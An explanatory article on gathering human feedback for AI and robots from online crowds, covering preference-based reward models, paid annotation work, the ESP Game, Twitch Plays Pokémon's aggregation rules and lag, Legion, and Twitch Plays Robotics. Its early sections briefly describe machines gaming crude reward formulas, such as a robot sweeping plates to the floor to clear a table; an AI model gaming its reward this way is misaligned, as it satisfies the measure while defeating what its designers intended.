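# Crowdsourcing human feedback for robots and AI through online games and live streams

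## Human feedback, online crowds and games with a purpose

In robotics and artificial intelligence, human feedback is information that people give a machine about what it should do or how well it has done it. Most developers pay for this feedback, but since the 2000s a smaller number of researchers and hobbyists have gathered it from volunteers on the internet. Some built online games that produce useful data when people play them, and others put a robot on a live video stream and let viewers type what they wanted it to do. This is a form of crowdsourcing, in which many people, mostly strangers to the researchers and to one another, each do a small piece of the work.

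### Goals without a formula

A programmer who wants a machine to learn a task usually has to write a formula for what counts as success. In a video game, the score measures success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no such score. The formula would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a number, and it is unclear how to describe a well-scrambled egg in pixels and joint angles. A rough formula is easier to write, but a machine that maximises it often scores well without doing what its designer meant. For instance, if the formula only rewards having fewer objects on the table, a robot can score well by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

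"Be interesting" is even harder to specify formally. Matthews and Bongard, of the University of Vermont group that ran the stream Twitch Plays Robotics, chose this example in *Crowd grounding* (2020) because they saw no clear way to do it. Human feedback depends on people's ability to recognise many things they cannot define. A person who could never define "interesting" can still watch two simulated robots and pick the more interesting one.

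A person can give the machine a command, a judgement or a demonstration. A command is a word or phrase for what the machine should do, such as "jumping". A judgement evaluates what the machine has just done. For example, a viewer who watches a red robot and a blue robot try to jump can type "r" to judge the red one better. One person's yes, no or preference is called a reinforcement signal, and a choice between two behaviours is called a pairwise comparison. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task or driving the robot through it. For example, someone might steer a robot arm over the internet to lift a toy grocery item to a scanner, while software records the camera images and the arm's movements. Controlling a robot from a distance in real time is called teleoperation.

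Demonstrations give the most detail, but the person giving them must be able to perform the task. Matthews and Bongard point out that a person can show a humanoid robot how to walk, but would struggle to show a round robot how to roll, or a robot with an electromagnet for a hand how to grasp. Judging a robot's attempts takes less skill. A machine can't learn from a command unless someone also shows it how to carry it out or judges its attempts.

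### How machines learn from feedback

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the total reward over time. Christiano and colleagues thought that having people give the rewards directly would take far too much human time, since the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a second network to predict people's verdicts and let the machine learn from the predictions. Such a predictor is called a critic, or a reward model by developers of language models.

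The mathematics is short. The critic gives every moment of a video clip a reward, and adding these up gives one total for clip A and another for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(total A) / (exp(total A) + exp(total B)).

Equal totals give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Training adjusts the critic until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the odds of a win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters still make some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

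Imitation learning trains a machine from demonstrations instead of rewards. Each demonstration is a sequence of observations paired with the actions that the demonstrator took, and training pushes the machine's policy towards the same actions in similar situations. The method is now popular for robot arms, but according to *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025), it usually requires hundreds to thousands of demonstrations for a single task.

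In evolutionary search, which borrows from natural selection, software scores a population of candidate machines, deletes poor ones and replaces them with new candidates, often randomly altered copies of better ones. The score normally comes from a formula called the fitness function. Matthews and Bongard dropped the formula and let viewers' choices decide which simulated robots survived. Their search altered both the robots' bodies and the networks that controlled them.

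### Feedback for pay

Researchers had earlier trained machines on human ratings, though on simpler tasks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up with hired contractors. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of one- to two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 answers worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward formula, although each human-feedback result rests on a single run and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks. Results were weaker on Atari games. With 5,500 answers per game, the machine improved on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips may be hard to judge.

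More strikingly, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a formula, from 900 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves in less than an hour. At the US minimum wage, the labour for 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

The timing of the answers also mattered. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the critic captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it rallied endlessly. This test used simulated answers instead of human ones. Feedback has to continue while the machine changes, which is one reason an audience that stays around might be useful.

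Developers of language models now buy similar comparisons of written answers, along with critiques and model answers from experts. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies such workers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic. One contractor who captioned and rated videos took a job that paid up to $45 an hour; a dermatologist could earn up to $250. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay does not guarantee good work or good conditions. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to write their critiques. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task,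 after which workers who overran went unpaid.

Ordinary comparisons cost far less than expert hours, though estimates vary. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that used fewer than 20 trained annotators to build its reward models, gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking ten seconds to five minutes. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated $1.30 to $1.55 from an earlier project's wage bill. Their synthetic alternative, in which one language model writes the answers and another picks the better one, cost one to two cents.

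Banerjee and colleagues then spent equal sums on each kind of data. Up to $1,000, machine-made comparisons did at least as well as human ones in training models to be helpful. Human comparisons did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, they never matched the machine-made ones. A language model graded the results, and the researchers found that it agreed with two human checkers about as often as the checkers agreed with each other.

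For judgements of text, an unpaid crowd has to compete with software as well as contractors. These prices do not apply to robot demonstrations. Mirchandani and colleagues write that researchers or hired operators record most datasets in-house, in long and tedious sessions on costly hardware.

### The ESP Game

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn proposed a different source of labour, people who are already playing games. In a game with a purpose, ordinary play produces data that somebody needs. The first well-known example was the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish designed to label images on the Web with descriptive words (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, 2004). Software at the time could not do this reliably, and paying people to do it was very expensive.

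The game pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same image. They cannot communicate. Each types words until both have typed the same one, and then they score and move to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to get through 15 images. In one example, the first player tries "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the second tries "handbag" and then "purse", so "purse" becomes a label for the image. The instructions tell players to think like each other and never mention describing the image. But since the image is all the two have in common, the easiest way to think alike is to type what is in it.

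This rule checked the labels without anyone at the university having to know the right answer, because a word that two independent strangers both chose is probably a sensible one. To keep labels from repeating, another rule made each agreed word taboo for the next pair who saw that image, so later players had to find something more specific.

A large group could in principle cheat by agreeing in public to type "a" for every image, which would make the matches useless as labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish started games only at 30-second intervals, so that friends who logged in together would not be paired, and required partners to have different internet addresses. They planned to detect mass cheating by watching for a sudden fall in the time pairs took to agree, and then to match players with recordings of earlier games played honestly. The recordings also gave people a partner when nobody else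 was online.

In four months of 2003, the game drew 13,630 players, who produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Over 80% of them came back on another day, 33 played more than 1,000 games each, and a Science News reporter found it hard to stop playing.

To test label quality, von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 images, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had not played the game. On average, the raters said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe an image to someone who could not see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with the image. The sample was small and came from the 1,023 images that had more than five labels at the time, so the test did not cover images with five or fewer labels.

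However, using agreement as a check rewards players for entering whatever word the other player is most likely to type. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that players therefore favour obvious labels, many of which a language model could have inferred from the labels already there. Such labels may be correct but add very little information.

Von Ahn's later games used other tests. In Phetch, one player writes a description of an image and three others race to find that image among a million or more. According to Science News Explores' *Games with a Purpose*, the program keeps the descriptions that lead to quick results. A description therefore has to be useful to another person, which is a stricter test than agreement. Google licensed the ESP Game in 2006 for its own version, Image Labeler, which it shut down in September 2011 along with the rest of Google Labs,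 according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013).

### Live streams and chat

A live-streaming site carries video from one broadcaster to many viewers as it happens. Twitch, which opened in 2011 and now belongs to Amazon, is the best-known such site for video games. Each broadcaster has a channel with a chat where viewers can type short public messages. Most of these messages are conversation, but a program can also read the chat and treat certain messages as instructions. In 2014, the channel Twitch Plays Pokémon let its audience steer a video-game character this way.

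The set-up for a robot is much the same. The Vermont group simulated its robots on a server and streamed the video to Twitch, while a chatbot, a program connected to the chat, picked out the messages that counted as commands or judgements. Using Twitch meant that the researchers did not have to build a website or deliver the video themselves, and viewers could talk to each other in the chat.

A drawback of this arrangement is the lag between an event in the program and a viewer's reply to it. Video takes time to reach viewers, the delay differs from one viewer to the next, and people need time to think and type. A "yes" may arrive after the robot it was meant for has left the screen. Paid raters who work through recorded clips don't have this problem, because the software can match each reply to its clip.

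### Play as payment

In all these projects, people get entertainment and researchers get feedback without paying wages. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected people to help label the Web because they wanted to play, not out of goodwill. Mirchandani and colleagues make a similar case for gamification, which adds game elements such as points, stories or leaderboards to a task that is not a game. They argue that money can limit how far data collection grows, and that relying on enjoyment might avoid this limit.

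A pair of ESP players produced 3.89 labels a minute, so the labels from those four months took nearly 11,000 hours of players' time if two live people made each one. At the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used, the possible saving is a little under $80,000.

However, somebody has to make the task fun and keep it fun, and players can leave at any moment. Rewards that appeal to a designer may not interest the audience. Matthews and Bongard gave viewers points for judging robots. Viewers could spend the points on new surroundings for the simulation, such as different objects for the robots to encounter, but they very rarely did.

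## How a live audience controls one character

On 12 February 2014, an anonymous developer began streaming the video game Pokémon Red on Twitch and let anyone in the chat press its buttons. More than a million people took part in Twitch Plays Pokémon over the next 17 days, and they finished the game. The participants were unpaid, and the developer was not doing research or training a machine. But anyone who lets a live audience control a robot faces the same problem of turning many people's messages into one action. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule.

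### The bot and the buttons

In Pokémon Red, the player walks a character around a map, capturing creatures and training them to fight, and needs eight medals to reach the final battle. Fights take place in turns, so the game waits while the player thinks, which suits a slow and disorganised crowd. Seven commands are enough to finish the game: "up", "down", "left", "right", "a" to accept, "b" to cancel and "start" to open the menu. A chatbot passed these words from the chat to the game and ignored everything else.

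At first, the bot forwarded commands in the order they arrived, a rule later called "anarchy". The game could perform only one action at a time, and any command that arrived during an action had no effect. Each action took less than a second, but with thousands of people typing, the outcome was close to a random draw. *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (2019) describes a command's chance of being picked as equal to its share of the messages. If 60% of players type "right" and 5% type "down", the next action is "right" about 60% of the time and "down" about 5%.

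The large audience also strained the system, and viewers saw the game 20 to 30 seconds late. By the time a player's "up" command reached the game, the character had usually moved.

The crowd took about 15 times as long to finish Pokémon Red as a single player, who needs 26 hours on average. *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon* (2014) modelled anarchy as a random process. It found that uncoordinated input from a crowd helps, but that anarchy, though fun to watch, is a poor way to finish the game quickly.

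### The vote and the start9 protest

Much of what researchers know about the event comes from the physicists Aleta and Moreno's analysis of the chat log. In *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019), they report that the crowd got stuck in a puzzle for almost 24 hours, and on the sixth day the developer took the stream down to change the rule. When it came back 15 minutes later, the bot counted commands for 10 seconds and then executed the most popular one. The developer soon cut the wait to 5 seconds. In an earlier version of the study, *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2018), they write that players could now chain up to nine commands in one message; for example, "a2" pressed the "a" button twice.

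Many players disliked the vote and protested by typing "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly so that the character could not move. In barely three minutes, these messages rose from 4 a minute to over 300, and the protest stalled the game for more than eight minutes. The new rule made this easy because a group that agrees on one message can outvote a larger group that splits its votes between several directions, and each "start9" that won used up nine button presses. The developer gave in and restored the old rule.

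Two hours later, the developer introduced a compromise in which players could vote on the rule itself by typing "democracy" or "anarchy". The bot calculated

share for democracy = democracy voters / (democracy voters + anarchy voters).

When this share rose above 0.75, the game switched to democracy, and the bot counted commands for 5 seconds before each action. (*Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* gives the wait as 20 seconds.) The game returned to anarchy only when the share fell below 0.25. The developer later changed the thresholds to 0.80 and 0.50, which made democracy harder to enter and easier to leave.

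Nearly 400,000 players voted on the mode. Of these, 54% voted only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy and 18% at least once for each. Even so, most of the rest of the game took place under anarchy, partly because the threshold for switching to democracy was high. If the players who voted for only one mode had all voted equally often, democracy would have had 54 of every 82 votes, or 66%, which was not enough to switch.

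Aleta and Moreno found that democracy also failed to last because its supporters stopped voting on the mode and started playing whenever they won. Their opponents kept voting and soon brought anarchy back. Democracy lasted longer in the safari zone, an area that ejects the character after a limited number of steps, where its supporters learned to keep voting. Few people changed sides. Players were still sending the protest command "start9" ten days later, but fewer than 10% of them had been part of the original protest.

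Aleta and Moreno suggest that some players preferred anarchy because the game was always responding to somebody, whereas under democracy it moved only once every 5 seconds. They based this guess on other research into why people enjoy games and did not ask the players. The guess is plausible, and it would be a problem for anyone hoping to use an audience as free labour, because the rule that gives the best control may not be the one people want to play under.

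### Fifteen hours at the ledge

On the third day, before the developer had introduced any voting, the crowd reached an area players came to call the ledge. A single player taking the best route can cross it in less than two minutes, but the crowd took over 15 hours.

In Pokémon, the character can drop down a ledge but can't climb back up. Part of the route runs along the top of a ledge, where the only useful command is "right". If the character goes down, it has to walk back and start the path again. The log contains almost seven hours of alternating bursts of "right" and "left", as the character fell and the players walked it back. They then got past the hard part, but lost a fight against a computer-controlled trainer and had to start the area again, so bad steering was not the only reason for the 15 hours.

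Aleta and Moreno built a Markov model of the area, a simulation that moves from one state to the next with certain probabilities. Each state is a combination of the tile the character stands on and the direction it faces. Direction matters because the character needs one command to turn and another to step forward. In the 2018 version of the study, the area has 467 tiles, which with four directions makes 1,868 states.

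In the simplest kind of Markov model, the probabilities depend only on the present state. The players, however, could only see an old one. If x(m) is the character's state at step m and the lag is n steps long, a player who always wants to take the shortest route sends

command at step m = best command for state x(m − n).

The game then applies this command to the character at its current position, x(m). Aleta and Moreno set the lag to 25 seconds. When they made every player follow this formula, the character got stuck in a loop and never reached the exit.

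They next simulated 100 players of three types at each step. The herd followed the formula, noisy players typed at random, and griefers always typed "down". With no griefers and 1% noisy players, the crowd did get out, but it took nearly 3,000 hours on average, or about four months. Adding noisy players quickly reduced that time, and the escape was fastest when they made up around 40% of the crowd. Griefers usually slowed the escape, but they could speed it up when there were few noisy players, because their commands also broke the loop.

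The real lag changed with the number of players and the load on Twitch's servers, so its exact length at any moment is unknown. Aleta and Moreno also ran the model with lags of 20 and 30 seconds and got similar results.

### How lag turns agreement into a loop

A crowd can fail forever even when everyone in it knows the way, and a map simpler than the real one helps show why. The map is a long corridor whose only exit is a gap in the upper wall. The game executes one command a second, and each command moves the character one tile. The players all agree on what to do, but they see the picture 25 seconds late.

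1. The character starts far to the left of the gap, so everyone types "right".
2. When it reaches the gap, the players' screens still show it 25 tiles to the left. They keep typing "right", and it walks 25 tiles too far.
3. The screens now show it at the gap. Everyone types "up", and it bumps into the wall.
4. The screens then show it to the right of the gap, so everyone types "left". When it passes the gap again, the screens show it 25 tiles to the right, so it keeps going and ends up 25 tiles to the left.
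5. Everyone types another useless "up", and then "right" again.

The character passes the gap every 51 seconds but never goes through it. More agreement among the players would not help, because they are all responding to the same outdated picture.

A stray "up" at the right moment would get the character out. If 40% of the commands are random picks from the four directions, then 10% of all commands are random "ups", and the character should escape after roughly ten passes. If only 1% are random, it takes about 400 passes, or nearly six hours. But random commands at the ledge can also knock the character down, so the best level of noise in Aleta and Moreno's model is well below 100%.

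### Were the disobedient players the key?

Aleta and Moreno conclude that players who deviated from the norm, including griefers, people typing at random and very smart individuals, "were the ones that made finishing this part possible". The broad claim is hard to dispute, because somebody had to do something other than react to the outdated picture. There is much weaker evidence that disorder itself got the crowd through, though the claim is easily read that way.

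The model is flawed because its herd never allows for the lag. In the corridor, a player who knows about the delay can type "up" when the screen shows the character 25 tiles short of the gap. If everyone does this, the character gets out on its first pass without any noise. Anticipating is harder under anarchy, since nobody can be sure which commands the game will execute in the meantime. Still, Aleta and Moreno acknowledge that an unknown share of players knew about the lag and tried to correct for it. Their log of this part of the game recorded time only to the minute, so they could not tell players who were thinking ahead from those typing at random.

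The model therefore shows that random commands can free a crowd that ignores the lag, but it is unknown whether they freed this one. The simulation did best at the 40% setting, and nobody measured how noisy the real players were.

Aleta and Moreno estimated how common griefers were among the most active 5% of players, who had each sent more than 25 commands. Since the route hardly ever requires "down", they looked for people who typed it unusually often. About 7% of this group were outliers by a standard statistical test, and 1% met a stricter test, which required more than half of a player's commands to be "down". Neither test measures intent, so a confused player could count as a griefer. Leaving out less active players may not have affected the results much, because the mix of commands changed over time in much the same way among people who sent one or two commands as among people who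 sent dozens.

Stray commands are only useful if the aggregation rule lets them through. A majority vote discards them, so a crowd that voted in the corridor would loop forever unless most voters allowed for the lag. But voting makes the lag easier to allow for, because with one action every 5 seconds, a player has to think five actions ahead instead of 25. Voting also protects the crowd from a few bad commands, so it suited the safari zone, where every wasted step mattered.

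### Other ways to merge live inputs

Anarchy and democracy are only two of the possible rules. Three years before Twitch Plays Pokémon, *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) compared five rules and presented Legion, a system that lets a group of online workers share control of one person's computer. The owner draws a box around part of the screen and describes a task. Legion streams video of the box to the workers and sends their key presses and clicks back through an aggregation rule, which the researchers call an input mediator.

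Legion's workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They earned 5 cents if the group completed the task and up to 10 cents more depending on their speed and how often they agreed with the others. In a test where workers typed a letter that appeared on the screen, the average delay was about 0.85 seconds, including reaction time. Lag was therefore a much smaller problem than on Twitch.

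In the main experiment, workers drove a small wheeled robot with a webcam around some obstacles and into a tea kettle a few feet away. The robot drifted badly to the left when driven straight. Three students on site with the researchers took 46 seconds on average to reach the kettle. The researchers then ran ten trials with each rule and stopped any that lasted more than ten minutes. They also tested three of the rules on copying a handwritten table into a spreadsheet.

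| Rule | What reaches the machine | Robot runs completed | Average time with robot | Spreadsheet runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Input from one worker chosen at random | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds | Not tested |
| Mob | Every input from every worker, in order of arrival | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds | Not tested |
| Vote | The most popular input in each second, with some votes counting more | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds | 0 of 10 |
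| Active | Input from one random worker, replaced if they stop | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Leader | Input from the worker who has agreed most with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds | 9 of 10 |

Mob is close to anarchy, and Vote is close to democracy. Their times did not differ statistically significantly, and both were slower than giving one person control at a time. Solo was fastest when it worked, but it often failed because the worker left. Active and Leader solved this by passing control to someone else.

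Lasecki and colleagues explain the weakness of voting with an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side. Some workers want to go left and others right, and both plans are good. If the vote is close and people come and go, "left" may win one second and "right" the next, so the robot follows a route nobody chose and drives into the obstacle. A single leader can carry out one plan from start to finish. The spreadsheet had more possible inputs and could be filled in many orders, which may be why voting failed there every time.

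To pick a leader, Legion gives every worker a weight and updates it each second:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × agreement.

Here α is a number below 1 that controls how much a worker's previous weight counts. Agreement compares a worker's mix of actions with the whole group's, and ranges from 0 if they have no action in common to 1 if the proportions are identical. If α were 0.9, a worker with a weight of 0.5 who then agreed perfectly would move up to 0.55. Groups finished the robot task significantly faster with leaders chosen this way than with leaders chosen at random, but not the spreadsheet task. Each rule had only ten trials, and only about three workers were voting in any given second, so the results may not carry over to an audience of thousands.

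Measuring agreement also changed how people behaved. When an early version of Legion showed workers which key the crowd had chosen, they began copying it to raise their scores. The quality of the input fell, so the researchers removed the display. The ESP Game avoided this problem by preventing partners from communicating, but people in a public chat can see each other's messages.

Lesniak and Maistro (2022) looked more closely at timing in *Crowdsourcing Controller*. In their game, a group controls one dinosaur that has to jump over or duck under obstacles. With fixed time windows, two players' inputs for the same obstacle can fall in different windows, so their votes don't count together. They instead let the players' inputs determine when the window occurred. Once half the players had given an input, the program waited another 150 milliseconds and then counted all inputs from roughly the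 last 300 milliseconds.

Each player also had a reliability score based on agreement with the majority. Suppose eight players vote to jump and one votes to duck. With the settings in the experiment, the one who voted to duck loses 0.4 points and the other eight gain 0.05 each, so the total stays the same. Scores start at 1 and can fall to −0.5. A vote from a player with a negative score counts against the chosen action, so even someone who deliberately presses the wrong button can help the group.

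In a test with nine university students, the flexible window had a larger effect than the reliability scores. Groups scored an average of 255 with both features, 194 with the flexible window and a plain majority vote, and 76 with fixed windows and reliability scores. The students had similar skills, which limited how much the reliability scores could help. In a separate test with 14 simulated players of very different ability, reliability scores raised the average from 474 to 852. The best simulated player scored 1,182 alone, so the group would have scored higher by giving it full control.

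Both Legion and the dinosaur game treat agreement with the crowd as a sign of skill, which is reasonable when everyone sees the same thing at nearly the same time. But at the ledge, if most players were responding to a picture that was 25 seconds old, a player who correctly anticipated the lag could have kept disagreeing with them and lost influence.

Work on crowd-controlled robots has continued to draw on Legion's ideas. For a system called CrowdDrone, Salisbury's *Crowd Robotics* (2018) compared mob and leader rules with a real-time majority vote and a version of the Borda count, which gives each option more points the higher voters rank it. According to *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017), Salisbury's earlier work on such rules shortened the time robot tasks take.

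Another approach gives the audience a job that doesn't require steering. In TwitchGo, a student project that Winiarski, Giełdowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *HeROS*, two people stand next to a board and drive small robots that compete to collect balls. Viewers on Twitch type messages that trigger mechanical obstacles on the board, such as a spinning tile, to help or hinder either side. A late message may miss its target, but it can't steer a robot into a wall because viewers don't control the robots' movement.

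### Commands without judgements

A researcher training a robot on the log of Twitch Plays Pokémon would have many commands but very few judgements of the character's moves. The message "right" doesn't show whether the previous move was good or whether the viewer liked the result of moving right.

The commands are also flawed as demonstrations. Each one was a response to an out-of-date scene, and the character's next move depended on commands from many strangers with different plans. A researcher could try to match each command to the scene its sender saw, but the lag kept changing and the ledge log recorded times only to the minute. Without this correction, a machine that copied the commands would learn to wander without making progress.

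Some players gave opinions on what had happened. Aleta and Moreno measured frustration by counting the letter "o" in messages that said "no". The average rose on the eleventh day, when the crowd tried to fetch one of the strongest Pokémon and accidentally released 12 others, including some of its best. Such messages were a form of feedback, but they rarely identified a particular action, and players had no agreed way to say that something had gone well. The votes for anarchy and democracy were clear judgements, but of the rule rather than the character's behaviour.

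Legion's server could record and replay the crowd's inputs, which the researchers did successfully with both the robot and a spreadsheet. The person who requested the task decided whether the crowd had completed it, giving one verdict for the whole run. Lasecki and colleagues also mention, but did not test, having some workers control the machine while a separate group votes on whether they are doing a good job. If a robot chose its own actions, it could learn from these votes as reinforcement signals.

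## How chat messages become rewards for simulated robots

Viewers of Twitch Plays Robotics proposed a command, watched a simulated robot move by itself for 30 seconds and typed whether it had obeyed. The University of Vermont group ran the stream three times and changed the rules each time. The votes had no effect on the robots in the 2015 version, but they helped decide which robots survived in the two later versions.

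| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22 days from 29 October | 18 July to 18 August | 29 May 2019 to 13 March 2020 |
| Robots on screen | One | One | Two |
| Choice of command | Three-minute vote | Three-minute vote | Random draw from all proposals |
| Example of a vote | "by" (the blue robot obeyed) | "by" (the blue robot obeyed) | "b" (the blue robot did better) |
| Changes to the robots | New random movements every 30 seconds | Altered copies of better robots replaced worse ones | Altered copies of better robots, or new random robots, replaced worse ones |

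### Choosing the command

In 2015 and 2017, the software counted the commands that viewers typed during a three-minute window. The most common one became the command for the next three minutes, long enough for six robots to have a turn. Anetsberger and Bongard report in *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* that in 2015 the robots received the command "jump" 385 times and "walk forward", the second most common, 58 times.

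The 2015 software treated almost any chat message of 3 to 29 characters as a proposal, so a passing remark could count as a vote. Later versions required a marker. In 2017, viewers typed an exclamation mark before a command, according to Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs*, and in 2019 they typed an asterisk.

In the 2019 version, the software drew a command for each pair of robots at random from everything viewers had proposed since the stream began. A command's chance matched its share of the proposals, as in the anarchy mode of Twitch Plays Pokémon, so less popular commands could also be chosen. Matthews and Bongard started the list with "moving" and "being interesting". Viewers proposed 641 commands, including "math", but the most popular were all physical, such as "walking", "jumping" and "clapping".

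### Matching late votes to robots

In 2015, the video reached viewers 10 to 20 seconds late. To match late votes to the right robot, the software gave successive robots different colours, and viewers began each vote with the first letter of that robot's colour.

Suppose a blue robot runs from second 0 to second 30. A viewer with a 20-second delay sees it from second 20 to second 50. When she types "bn" at second 45, the server is already running an orange robot, but the "b" shows that she means the blue one. The program accepted votes for the current robot and the one before it, so she could vote on the blue robot until second 60, 10 seconds after it left her screen.

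The 2017 version rotated through six colours, so three minutes passed before a colour repeated. Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) still warn in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* that a vote could go to the wrong robot if the server had switched to the next robot before the viewer typed it. They do not explain why the colour letter failed to prevent this, or how often it happened. Repeated colours are an unlikely cause, because a vote would have had to arrive at least two and a half minutes late.

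In 2019, the population had only ten robots, and each kept its own colour until the software deleted it. When a viewer typed "r", the software credited the vote to the red robot's most recent appearance. A robot could not reappear until three more pairs had run, so viewers had about 90 seconds after a run ended to vote on it, which should have been enough for any normal delay. A typing mistake could still change the result of an earlier comparison, because the wrong letter might belong to another robot.

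### Turning votes into numbers

To combine the yes and no votes on one run, the researchers calculated

normalised reinforcement = (yes votes − no votes) / (yes votes + no votes).

Three yes votes and one no vote give a score of (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A single no vote gives −1. In August 2017, two viewers disagreed about whether a blue robot was running. One voted no because it was only walking, and the other voted yes and replied, "thats how i run". Their two votes give a score of 0.

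The formula ignores how many people voted, so a single no vote produces the same score as fifty unanimous ones. This mattered because votes were scarce. In 2015, viewers cast 7,503 votes on 6,388 runs, or about 1.2 per run, so most scores rested on one person's opinion. Only 28% of the votes were yes. Under "jump", about 78% of the runs with any votes had only no votes.

The 2017 version also scored the commands, to help viewers find out which ones the robots could learn. It divided the time between the first and last proposal of a command into two equal halves and calculated

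C = (Y2 − N2) − (Y1 − N1).

Y1 and N1 are the yes and no votes in the first half, and Y2 and N2 are those in the second. Suppose "jump" gets 10 yes and 20 no votes in the first half, then 18 yes and 12 no votes in the second. The score is (18 − 12) − (10 − 20) = 16, which suggests the robots have improved. A command that every robot obeys from the start, such as "be a robot", scores close to zero if it gets about the same number of votes in each half.

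However, C also rises when the audience grows. If a command gets 5 yes votes in the first half and 50 in the second, with no votes against it in either half, it scores 45 even if the robots have not changed. Normalised reinforcement would be 1 in both halves, correctly showing no improvement.

Viewers also had scores, but the project's accounts of how they earned points differ. Mahoor and colleagues write that each vote or command earned one point. According to the Twitch Plays Robotics FAQs, viewers earned points when other people voted yes under commands they had backed. If the FAQs are right, backing "be a robot" would have been a good way to earn points, even though the command score was designed to discourage it.

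### 2015: votes on random movement

The first version had two robots, which took turns for an hour each. One was a chain of three blocks with two hinges, and the other had a three-part body, four legs and six hinges. A robot's controller, which determines how its joints move, was a short formula. At time t, each joint moved towards the angle

α sin(βt + γ),

where α sets how far the joint swings, β how fast, and γ where in the swing it starts. Every 30 seconds, the software picked new random values for every joint.

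The command had no effect on these formulas, so a robot moved just as randomly under "jump" as under "crawl forward". The command's only use was to let viewers know what to look for. A robot could obey only by luck, which helps explain the large number of "no" votes.

Because the robots did not adapt to the votes, this version could not train them. It did show that the votes were related to what the robots did. Under "jump", robots that spent less time touching the ground tended to get better scores. After the stream ended, Anetsberger and Bongard used the votes to train models to predict viewers' verdicts.

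### 2017: votes decide who survives

The second version began with 50 robots of ten body types, including a snake, a six-legged crab and a ball with a pendulum inside. A small neural network now controlled each robot. The network received readings from the robot's sensors and one number representing the command, so in principle a robot could react differently to "jump" and "stop".

Viewers could vote on two things. They typed "y" or "n" for whether the robot obeyed, and "l" or "d" for whether they liked or disliked it. While one robot was on screen, the software chose two others at random and compared three numbers:

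- obedience, which is yes votes minus no votes
- popularity, which is likes minus dislikes
- the number of times each robot had appeared.

One robot beat another if it had higher obedience and higher popularity and had not appeared more often. The software then replaced the loser with a randomly altered copy of the winner. If neither robot won, both stayed. The rule about appearances prevented a robot from winning just because it had more chances to collect votes.

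For example, suppose robot A has an obedience of 5, a popularity of 2 and six appearances, while robot B has an obedience of −4, a popularity of 0 and eight appearances. A wins, and a copy of it replaces B. But if B's popularity were 3, it would survive despite its disobedience. In its FAQs, the project encourages viewers to use likes this way. A robot that jumps under the command "do not jump" has failed, but it might be worth keeping for when somebody asks for a jump.

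The FAQs compare voting to giving a pet a treat, which is slightly misleading because the votes changed only an individual robot's chances of survival, not its behaviour.

The main population produced too few interesting new behaviours, and Mahoor and colleagues thought viewers would be more likely to stay if they kept seeing new ones. The team therefore created a second population of 200 robots, which evolved off screen without any votes. The software ran each robot twice, once with its command input set to +1 and once with it set to −1, and scored the robot by the distance between its two paths. An altered copy replaced its parent if it scored higher.

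Every hour, the software chose one of the 200 at random, coloured it silver and moved it into the main population, where it replaced the robot that had appeared least often. These robots had learned to react differently to different inputs, but their training hadn't taught them which reaction was right. A robot that walked left under +1 and right under −1 would score well, even if the commands behind those numbers were "jump" and "stop".

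### Catastrophic forgetting

Mahoor and colleagues hoped the robots would obey more commands as the month went on. They did not see this happen, and they mainly blame catastrophic forgetting.

Catastrophic forgetting usually refers to a neural network losing an old skill when it learns a new one. In Twitch Plays Robotics, a skill could also be lost when the robots that have it are deleted. For example, if "jump" is popular for an hour, robots that jump collect yes votes and their copies spread through the population. If viewers then switch to "stop", those robots keep jumping, get no votes and lose to robots that barely move. By the time somebody asks for "jump" again, most of the robots that jump have been deleted.

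The obedience score made this worse because it combined the votes from all commands into one total. A robot that had obeyed "jump" perfectly could lose its lead during a few minutes of "stop". The software had no way to protect a robot for being the best at one particular command.

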